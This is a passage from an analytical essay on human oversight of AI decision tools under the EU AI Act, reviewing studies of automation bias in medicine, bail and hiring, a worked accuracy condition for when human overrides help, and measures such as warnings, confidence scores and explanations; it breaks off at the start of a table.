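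Gitau expects the same in medicine. If pathologists leave ordinary samples to the AI, they see less of the full range of cells and may become worse at recognising when the AI is wrong. A recruiter who reads only the top five applications for two years might lose her ability to recognise a good application written in unusual words.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and in 22.4% of 648 after.

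This comparison took place in real clinics and measured an outcome that matters to patients, but it was observational, so the patients and the doctors' workload may have differed between the two periods. It also cannot show why detection fell. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* describes the finding as a possible dependence effect and leaves open whether the doctors' focus or gaze had changed. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill that took years to acquire. It seems at least as likely that doctors had got used to waiting for the AI's marker and searched less actively when it was absent.

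Evidence on whether AI improves or erodes endoscopists' skills is still scarce, according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a later prospective trial that uses Norway's endoscopy registry to measure how often doctors find larger polyps.

### How far wrong advice moves doctors

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how radiologists respond to wrong AI advice. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms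 that the radiologists rated correctly.

| Readers | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. According to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers did not compare these ratings with readings done without AI, so the radiologists' unaided accuracy is unknown. The gap between the columns therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones. If inexperienced readers would have rated only 50% correctly on their own, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 30 percentage points, not 60. The experiment shows that suggestions strongly influence radiologists, but not how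 often a real product misleads them, which also depends on how often that product is wrong.

In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to judge from 200 knee MRI scans whether a ligament had torn. Each clinician read all the scans twice, 14 days apart, once with a real AI system and once without. The order of the two readings was random.

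The clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with AI, but they still made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings. In 132 of these (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the clinician had judged the same scan correctly without it. Wang and colleagues attribute these 132 mistakes to automation bias.

The 45.5% is a share of the mistakes that remained after AI had made them much less common. It is not the chance that a clinician follows wrong advice, which was closer to a quarter. The AI was wrong in about 7% of readings where the clinician had been right alone, and in 1.7% of all readings the clinician was right alone but wrong with the AI.

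Even a quarter may be too high. In 0.8% of readings, the clinician was wrong without AI and right with it, although the AI was wrong. The AI's diagnosis can hardly have led her to the right answer, so she had presumably just changed her mind about a difficult scan. Some changes from right to wrong must have happened in the same way. Separating these changes from automation bias would have required each clinician to read the scans twice *without* AI.

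The interviews after the test are relevant to what Article 14 requires. Before the test, the researchers had shown the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and told them not to rely on the system completely, especially when it displayed low confidence. The clinicians still followed its wrong diagnoses most often when it displayed a confidence of only 25%. All 20 clinicians interviewed denied that the AI had misled them. They knew that the system made mistakes, and probably knew that people can rely on it too much, but they didn't recognise overreliance in their own decisions.

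In general, these clinicians arguably had the awareness that point (b) of Article 14(4) calls for, but they lacked it in the particular case, where it would have helped.

### Advice from language models

Unlike a system that outputs only a diagnosis and a confidence level, a language model also gives reasons, which can contain mistakes of their own. NEJM Clinician, a medical journal's digest of research, summarises a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious clinical errors. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the model, and those given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

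Physicians were randomly assigned to receive the flawed suggestions, so the errors almost certainly caused the lower scores. Under the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the reviewers who scored the answers did not know each physician's group. The physicians could choose whether to use the model, according to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. That is closer to normal work than a test in which everyone must look at the advice.

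The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone or only missed the help that the other group received. It also doesn't show that the 20-hour course was useless, because everyone had taken it. But physicians remained vulnerable even after that much training, which should concern employers who plan to provide only an hour.

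Measures of reliance in other studies of language models need careful interpretation. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counted automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the model's wrong suggestion. This includes trainees who would have made the same mistake alone. Wang and colleagues counted only people who had been right without AI, so the two rates are not comparable, even though both are called automation bias.

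*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a study of blood diseases, reports that physicians' second answers were much more likely to stay the same or get worse when a model gave what the paper calls a biased response. The odds ratio was 45.9, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 6.2 to 5,868, so the size of the effect is practically unknown. An unchanged answer is also not necessarily a sign of overreliance, because the physician may have read a bad response and rightly ignored it. Many participants rated the biased responses neutrally or negatively, which suggests that they noticed something wrong. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect.

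People also seem to have trouble telling when a chatbot has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and then worked on diagnoses with a chatbot. They did not reliably distinguish its helpful influence from the harmful. This fits the interviews about the knee scans, though second-year students would probably do worse at this than practising clinicians.

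Most of this evidence concerns models well behind those in use in late 2026. Trials with later models have begun. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, mainly to test a countermeasure. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes on such cases, but this won't necessarily make users more careful. In visual search, people are more likely to miss targets when they are rare. If the same is true here, the remaining mistakes will be harder to catch.

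### Underreliance and when it prevails

Doctors also leave good advice unused. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work on written cases using their usual resources, with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

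The physicians with the model evidently got little of that advantage. They may have rejected correct answers, which would be underreliance. They may also have asked questions that didn't elicit those answers, leaving them with no correct answer to reject. The scores alone do not distinguish between these explanations.

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use automated advice even when it is better than the alternative. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of algorithm aversion as the opposite of automation bias. According to *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal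 Endoscopy*, doctors performing colonoscopies may become averse to AI when they see it misjudge a growth or raise too many alerts.

Whether people rely too much or too little on a system seems to depend largely on whether they can see its mistakes. An experienced doctor can see that an alert on healthy tissue is wrong, and after 20 of those she may ignore the next one even if it is right. If the system fails to flag a growth that she has also missed, she doesn't find out that it made a mistake. So frequent false alarms should tend to produce underreliance, while a system that is usually right but sometimes fails to flag a problem should tend to lead people to miss that problem too. This is an inference, because no experiment described here directly varied how visible the mistakes were.

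The person's own ability also matters. In the knee study, AI corrected each sports medicine expert about four times on average and misled each fewer than two times. It corrected orthopaedic clinicians without that training an average of 36 times each and misled them 4.5 times. The less experienced clinicians followed more bad advice, but they also gained far more from good advice, so calling them too trusting would be an oversimplification. Clinicians in the study showed almost no underreliance. When the AI was right and a clinician had been wrong alone, the clinician reached the right answer with AI about 97% of the time.

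The same person can also overrely on a tool in some cases and underrely on it in others. A recruiter may dismiss the tool's assessments of sales staff, whom she knows well, and accept all its suggestions for software engineers. An average across all her decisions might then look balanced.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that one could read the AI Act's silence on underreliance as a deliberate choice to tolerate human error as long as people keep the power to decide. That position is coherent for a legislator, but it doesn't help an applicant whom the tool rightly ranked third if the recruiter ignores the list.

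In hiring, overreliance seems the greater danger. A biopsy can show a radiologist that the AI was wrong, but Laux and Ruschemeier note that for many decisions under oversight, the correct outcome is difficult or impossible to identify. A recruiter might notice a mistake if the tool ranked a former colleague 150th, but such cases are rare. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based preselection of job applicants, confirmed that decision quality depends on how intensively people verify the tool's output. A recruiter who never opens the low-ranked files sees hardly any evidence against the tool, so her trust in it can keep growing whether or not the tool is reliable.

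## When a human override improves the result

A recruiter who worries that she trusts the ranking tool too much could reject its output more often. She would catch more of its mistakes but also overturn some correct outputs. Whether her decisions improve depends on how often she does each and how good the tool is.

### The accuracy condition

Suppose the tool marks each applicant as suitable or unsuitable for an interview, and every mark is either right or wrong. Let p be the probability that a mark is right. The recruiter rejects wrong marks at rate h and right marks at rate f. Rejecting a mark switches it to the other option, which corrects the result if the mark was wrong and introduces an error if it was right.

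If nobody oversees the tool, its accuracy is p. With the recruiter, the right results are the right marks that she leaves alone, p(1 − f), plus the wrong marks that she corrects, (1 − p)h. Subtracting p from this total gives the gain in accuracy:

gain = (1 − p)h − pf

Overriding therefore helps only if h/f is greater than p/(1 − p), the odds that a mark is right. For a tool with 95% accuracy, those odds are 19 to 1, so the recruiter must be more than 19 times as likely to reject a mark when it is wrong as when it is right.

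The table works this out for 1,000 applications.

| Tool's accuracy (p) | Wrong marks rejected (h) | Right marks rejected (f) | Errors corrected | Errors added | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 4% | 30 | 38 | 94.2% |
| 95% | 60% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 96.1% |
| 80% | 60% | 4% | 120 | 32 | 88.8% |

A recruiter who catches 60% of the errors (h) and wrongly rejects 4% of the right marks (f) makes the 95% tool's results worse. In every 1,000 marks, she corrects 30 of the 50 wrong ones but spoils 38 of the 950 right ones. With the 80% tool, the same recruiter raises accuracy by almost nine percentage points. A more accurate tool is harder to improve on, and at 99% accuracy h would have to be more than 99 times f. Her detection rate may also fall as errors become rarer.

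Catching 60% of the errors may be optimistic. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice from multi-modal AI, participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. If a recruiter catches 40% of the errors of a tool that is right 95% of the time, she cancels out the gain by wrongly rejecting about 2% of its correct marks.

The condition also applies to any subset of the tool's outputs. A tool that is right 95% of the time overall might be right on only 70% of CVs with unusual wording, where h needs to be only 2.3 times f. The recruiter whose overrides make the results worse overall could improve them by overriding the tool only on those CVs.

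Choosing five people from 200 is harder than accepting or rejecting a mark. If the recruiter removes an unsuitable person from the top five, she still has to find a better one among the other 195. The condition therefore understates what she needs to do to improve a ranking.

### Errors that cost different amounts

Counting errors treats a missed error and a wrongly overturned output as equally bad. When the recruiter corrects 30 errors and adds 38, overriding still improves the result if a missed error is more than 38/30, or about 1.27, times as harmful as a wrongly overturned output. In general, if a missed error is c times as harmful, overriding improves the result when h/f exceeds p/(1 − p) divided by c.

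In hiring, c depends on whether the tool marks an applicant suitable or unsuitable. If it marks a good applicant unsuitable and nobody notices, she loses her chance of the job. If the recruiter wrongly overturns an "unsuitable" mark, the employer wastes an hour on an interview. Most people would put c well above 1.27 for "unsuitable" marks. For "suitable" marks the consequences are reversed, because missing an error wastes the hour and a wrong override shuts out a good applicant. So the recruiter should be quick to override the tool's rejections and slow to override its approvals, whereas an employer that looked only at total accuracy would tell the recruiter to override neither.

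The employer and the applicants may also disagree about c. An employer with hundreds of good applicants loses little when the tool rejects one, but the rejected applicant loses a great deal. Article 14 is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so providers should presumably give the applicant's loss substantial weight when designing the oversight, even if the employer would ignore it.

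### Sensitivity and threshold

The rates h and f come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out signals from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to overseers. They distinguish an overseer's sensitivity, which is how well she can detect errors, from her response bias, which is her tendency to report an error given the evidence she perceives. One can think of response bias as the level of doubt at which she overrides.

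Sensitivity, written d′, equals z(h) − z(f), where z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. For the recruiter with h = 0.6, d′ is about 2.0 when f = 0.04 and about 2.3 when f = 0.02. To halve her wrong rejections without missing more errors, she therefore has to get better at telling the system's errors from its correct outputs, not merely be more cautious.

She can still improve the result at her present level of skill by demanding stronger evidence of error. The standard model assumes that this evidence follows two equally wide bell curves, one for right outputs and one for wrong ones. With d′ at 2.0, if she demands enough evidence to lower f to 0.02, h falls to about 0.48. She then corrects 24 errors and adds 19, so accuracy rises to 95.5% instead of falling to 94.2%. Accuracy is highest, at 96.0%, with an even stricter threshold, where she catches only about 32% of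 errors and rejects 0.7% of right marks.

Under this model, the most accurate recruiter lets two thirds of the tool's errors through. An inspector who judged her by her detection rate would think her negligent. If missed errors do more harm than wrong overrides, she should lower her threshold again and accept worse overall accuracy.

Overreliance can come from poor sensitivity or from too high a threshold, and these need different remedies. Telling the recruiter to be more suspicious mainly lowers her threshold, which raises both h and f. Teaching her where the tool fails could raise her sensitivity. She also needs to be able to see signs of a mistake, because changing her threshold won't help her find one that leaves no trace on her screen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a search for cues that a system is behaving badly, and lists poor interfaces and too little viewing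 time among the things that make these cues hard to detect.

Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the threshold. Suppose one recruiter corrects 30 errors and adds 20, while another corrects 12 and adds 2. Both raise the accuracy of the 95% tool to 96%, but the first overturned 50 outputs and the second only 14, and different applicants suffered from their mistakes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that research on AI advice usually reports accuracy and agreement with the AI, which don't show whether a design has shifted people's evidence threshold.

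### Measures of appropriate reliance

The rates h and f don't show what the overseer would have decided alone. A recruiter who accepts a right mark may have relied on the tool or may simply have agreed with it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate these cases by having people decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. They count only cases in which the first decision and the advice differ, and they use two measures:

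- relative AI reliance: among cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which she switched to the right answer
- relative self-reliance: among cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer

These measures can be connected to the accuracy condition if we assume that the recruiter never changes her mind when the tool agrees with her. Then h is the share of the tool's wrong marks that she would have judged correctly alone, multiplied by her relative self-reliance. And f is the share of its right marks that she would have judged wrongly alone, multiplied by one minus her relative AI reliance. A low h can therefore mean that she gives way to the tool or that she can't judge the applicants herself. Warnings about automation bias could plausibly fix only the first problem.

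Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people recruited online, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate on its test data, but the researchers chose the reviews so that its advice was wrong on half of them. Among participants who received advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. Their accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it.

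When the AI's advice contradicted them, participants kept their first answer 71.9% of the time if the advice was wrong and 70.4% of the time if it was right. Schemmer and colleagues take the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the two rates are nearly equal, so participants seem to have stuck to their answers whatever the AI advised, and hardly told good advice from bad.

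That did little harm in the experiment because half of the advice was wrong. If the advice had been right 86% of the time and people had behaved the same way, their final accuracy would have been roughly 65%, far below that of the AI alone. People might have learned to trust more reliable advice, although they received no feedback during the main task.

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, clinicians reading knee scans did much better, accepting nearly all the correct advice and resisting most of the wrong advice. They were right on 96.4% of the readings with the AI's help, while the published figures imply that the AI alone was right on at most about 93%, so their willingness to overrule it improved the result. The clinicians could judge most scans without help, whereas the people judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance.

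Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if a person with AI advice performs better than both the person alone and the AI alone. By that standard, the knee clinicians relied on the AI appropriately, even though it sometimes misled them. However, according to Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), people are often unable to follow only the correct recommendations, even with explanations or other support.

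### When nobody agrees on the right answer

All of this arithmetic assumes that someone can say which outputs were wrong. For fairness, that is often impossible without first choosing a definition.

Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people apply for a post, and 40 of the younger and 20 of the older applicants are suitable. The tool invites exactly those 60 to interview. This result is fair if fairness means that suitable applicants have the same chance of an invitation whatever their age. It is unfair if fairness means inviting the same share of each group, because the tool invites 40% of the younger applicants and 20% of the older ones. A recruiter could equalise the shares by dropping ten suitable younger applicants and adding ten unsuitable older ones, so that 30 people from each group are invited. These 20 overrides would correct an unfair result under the second definition but introduce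 20 errors under the first.

Her h and f have no values until somebody picks a definition of fairness. Langer, Baum and Schlicker therefore include the choice of a fairness standard in their account of how people detect unfairness. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied at once, which makes it hard to turn a legal duty to reduce unfairness into a testable standard. The AI Act protects fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, but Article 14 doesn't specify which definition the recruiter should apply. It would be better for her employer to choose the definition in advance than for each recruiter to follow her own idea of fairness.

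Unfairness is also hard to see in a single case. A low score for one applicant returning from parental leave might be justified. If nearly all such applicants score low, something is probably wrong, but a recruiter who reviews files one by one may not notice.

Even when people agree on what would count as the right answer, they may be unable to observe it. An employer, for example, never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. Anyone measuring how well people override an AI system has to account for this problem.

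### Judges who receive risk scores

Bail decisions provide some of the best evidence on people with real discretion. In the United States, a judge may see an algorithm's estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit a crime before trial, and is free to disagree with it.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In 1,891 cases, chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history. The recommendation was either cash bail or a signature bond (release without a deposit). Random assignment helps with selective labels because both groups should contain about the same proportion of people who would offend if released. If more released people offend in one group, the judge must have missed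 more of them there. Comparing the groups therefore shows the difference in errors between them, but not the total number of errors in either.

Even when given the recommendation, the judge gave a signature bond in 162 of the 335 cases in which the score called for cash bail. Seeing the recommendations raised the judge's agreement with them by only 5.6 percentage points and didn't significantly change the rate of wrong decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no clear sign that the judge chose the right recommendations to override.

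But following the score in every case would probably have been worse, because it would have imposed cash bail on substantially more people who would have caused no trouble if released. Whether this makes the judge preferable depends on how bad each kind of error is, as in the hiring example. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone. For new violent crimes, the threshold is 0.35. Below these thresholds the data are inconclusive, and they don't favour the score at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. These are interim results from a single county, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them mainly to illustrate their method.

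Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved *at the same release rate*. A judge might override the algorithm only because she wants to release more people, and this comparison keeps that preference from counting for or against her. In signal detection terms, it separates differences in skill from differences in threshold. To estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, they used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release many more people than others.

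On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by overriding it at random.

The better judges had similar demographics and experience to the others, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and in similar cases, and they seem to have used the information available to it in much the same way. The difference apparently came from how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also tended to detain low-risk defendants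 after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

Counting overrides appears to be a poor way to check human oversight. Judges who improved the results and judges who harmed them had similar override rates, and an employer could not tell its good recruiters from its bad ones by their override rates either.

The two bail studies conflict less than they appear to. The risk score in Dane County was harsh, so following it would have led to many unnecessary cash bails, which Ben-Michael and colleagues count against it. Angelova and colleagues in effect adjusted the algorithm to be as lenient as each judge, then compared only how well the judge and the algorithm told risky defendants from safe ones. A score can be good at ranking people and still recommend cash bail too often. If so, changing the cut-off for everyone is a more sensible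 and direct correction than leaving it to individual judges.

Judges also respond to their own incentives. Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. For borderline defendants, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. This may be because judges who follow a recommendation risk less blame if the defendant offends. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed. Public scrutiny seems to have shifted the judges' threshold without making them better at spotting bad recommendations.

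Judges may also go back to old habits. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson examined what happened after Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores. Release rates rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their earlier practice. A forecast that assumed judges would follow the scores would have greatly overestimated the benefits.

### Screeners, doctors and hiring managers

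The strongest example in favour of human discretion comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers see a risk score for each report of abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate. A technical fault made the scoring tool display wrong scores for some reports. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.

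These workers had other information about the family, so a faulty score could look odd beside the rest of the file. A recruiter has a similar chance to notice an error if she opens the full application, but not if she sees only a name and a score. The faulty scores also differed from what the tool should have displayed, which makes them easier to detect than a mistake built into the model that affects the same kinds of people every time.

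Evidence from other professions is more discouraging. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) in which hiring managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires. This is the closest evidence to the recruiter's case, though it doesn't show that every override was a mistake. They also cite a study by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which an AI system's predictions made radiologists' decisions more accurate on average only when the radiologists also received contextual information about the patient. As with the better bail judges, people seem to add most when they have information that the AI doesn't.

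Overrides can also create unfairness that the system did not contain. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked people online to predict how risky defendants were. Participants who saw a risk score still made worse predictions than the score alone. They also responded to the score differently depending on the defendant's race, and using it led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. The participants were not judges, and nobody's freedom depended on their answers, so the result may not carry over to a courtroom. But it means that auditing only the tool for bias isn't enough.

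Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to improve results when people were better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

This pattern is roughly what the accuracy condition predicts. When the AI is much better than the person, p is high and the person will often be wrong when they disagree with it, so it is hard to keep f low enough. However, many experiments gave people the same information as the AI, and sometimes less. Overseers at work may know more than the AI, as the call workers did. The average therefore doesn't show that oversight fails everywhere, but an employer with an accurate tool should have some evidence that its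 recruiters' overrides help before it assumes that they do.

### Does requiring oversight legitimise flawed systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight that laws expect of them, and that requiring it anyway does harm. An agency can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. The algorithm then stays in use with its faults, and when something goes wrong, the person who was supposed to catch it gets the blame.

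Sterz and colleagues describe a related irony in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). Organisations often adopt AI because they hope it will decide better than human experts, then appoint those same experts to correct it. Sterz and colleagues also note cases in which operators caught a system's errors, so they don't share the view that oversight is hopeless. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), agrees with Green that adding a human does not in itself improve outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

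Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before the public and its representatives could approve the system. In the hiring case, the employer would have to measure its recruiters' h and f, or similar quantities, before buying the tool.

One reply to Green's objection is that the AI Act already requires more than a human presence. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system *effectively*, and this applies in addition to the Act's requirements on risk management, data, accuracy and robustness. A provider whose tool fails those requirements can't make up for it by relying on the recruiter's oversight, and her involvement doesn't take the tool out of the high-risk class. The objection is more damaging to California's rules,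 which exempt a tool that has a qualified reviewer.

The reply depends on what "effectively" means. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and that organisations can justify almost any kind of oversight after the fact. If authorities accept a trained recruiter and a working override button as proof of effective oversight, Article 14 will have the effect Green fears. So his objection works better as a warning about enforcement than as a reason to drop the requirement.

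A human decision may matter even if it is no more accurate than the tool's. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, cites a paper by Crootof, Kaminski and Price that identifies eight roles for a human in the loop, only one of which is improving accuracy. An applicant may reasonably feel that a person should consider her before turning her down, and that treating her purely as a score fails to respect her. She may also want to explain what the tool got wrong to someone who can change the decision.

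The appeal to dignity is plausible, but it doesn't support oversight in name only. A recruiter who approves a rejection in nine seconds has not considered the applicant in any sense the applicant would care about. Human review can also lower accuracy. In the example with the 95% tool, it gives eight more people in every 1,000 the wrong result. A legislature may decide that human consideration is worth the extra errors, but it should not then defend the rule as a way to reduce errors.

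Contestability can also make the results more accurate. Suppose the recruiter reviews a mark only when an applicant contests it. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 contest, and the tool was wrong about 30 of them. The tool's accuracy in these cases is only 70%, so h needs to be just over twice f for the review to improve accuracy. With h = 0.6 and f = 0.04, the recruiter corrects 18 errors and adds about three. Overall accuracy rises from 95% to about 96.5%, whereas it fell to 94.2% when the same recruiter reviewed every mark.

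This works only if people the tool assessed wrongly object more often than others. They can't object if they never learn that a tool assessed them, or why it rejected them, and those with little time or confidence may not object even if they know. In the example, 20 people with wrong marks don't object, and nobody looks at their files.

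## Ways to reduce overreliance

The company that sells the ranking tool controls what the recruiter sees and when. It can add warnings, confidence scores or explanations, require her to decide before she sees a ranking, hide some of the tool's outputs, or plant errors for her to find. Only her employer can decide how many files she gets, when she takes breaks and how much practice she has. Researchers have run controlled experiments on some of these measures, mostly with doctors and online volunteers, but have hardly tested others.

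### Warnings about automation bias

The easiest measure is a banner warning that scores may be wrong. It might make the recruiter more suspicious in general, but it doesn't help her identify which of 200 scores to suspect.

People can remain overreliant on AI even after strong warnings or training. Clinicians in the knee study by Wang and colleagues had seen examples of the AI's mistakes and still followed many of its wrong diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* studied physicians who had received 20 hours of AI training. Those who received flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who did not, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. They also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. Neither study had an unwarned or untrained group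 for comparison, so the examples and the training may have reduced overreliance somewhat.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance as one possible remedy. If a recruiter were told that a screening tool is right on 95% of ordinary CVs but only 70% of those with unusual wording, they would at least know which CVs to check first.

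Warnings are easy to build, but they lose their effect over time. A banner that appears above every ranking gives no information about any particular ranking, and the recruiter will probably stop reading it within a week.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score can show which outputs need checking only if it is calibrated, which means that about 80% of the outputs marked "80% confident" are right, and likewise at every other level. If a hiring tool displays 90% confidence on 100 ratings and only 70 of them are right, a recruiter who relies on the score will check too few.

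A tool's confidence scores can be well calibrated overall but much too high for one group. Suppose the tool shows 90% confidence on each of 100 CVs. It is right on 85 of the 90 ordinary ones and on five of the ten with unusual wording. That makes 90 correct out of 100, so the scores are perfectly calibrated overall, but the tool is right on only half of the unusual CVs. The provider should therefore test calibration separately for the kinds of CV that the tool handles badly, and the employer needs to know whether its own applicants resemble those in the test.

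The most recent trial is fairly encouraging. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging ratings from three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

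The gain may be smaller in ordinary use. Errors that a researcher inserts are probably easier for other models to detect than mistakes that language models make themselves, since different models may make the same mistakes. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either might have produced most of the gain.

Low confidence ratings don't always stop people from relying on an AI, either. In the knee study, overreliance was highest when the AI's confidence was low, perhaps because the clinicians found the same scans difficult. A number can also anchor people's judgement. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, a study of software that claims to detect AI-written text, starts from the hypothesis that a figure such as 87% looks precise and may settle a teacher's judgement before she has read the essay closely.

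### Explanations and citations

An explanation can help the recruiter check the AI's ranking, or it can simply make the ranking more convincing. According to earlier research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase overreliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, finding a way through a maze might take several minutes, but if the software draws its route, anyone can see in seconds whether the line crosses a wall.

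Many explanations don make an AI's output easier to check. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues that *AI Consilium* (2026) cites, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. A highlighted region of an X-ray shows which area the software relied on, but the clinician still has to make the diagnosis to know whether the software was right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI's output the harder it is to verify.

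Language models now often support their answers with citations, which look easy to check. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 physicians first answered each of 16 questions alone, then saw the system's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

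What they did when they and the system disagreed depended heavily on whether they thought that a source supported the system.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the system | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
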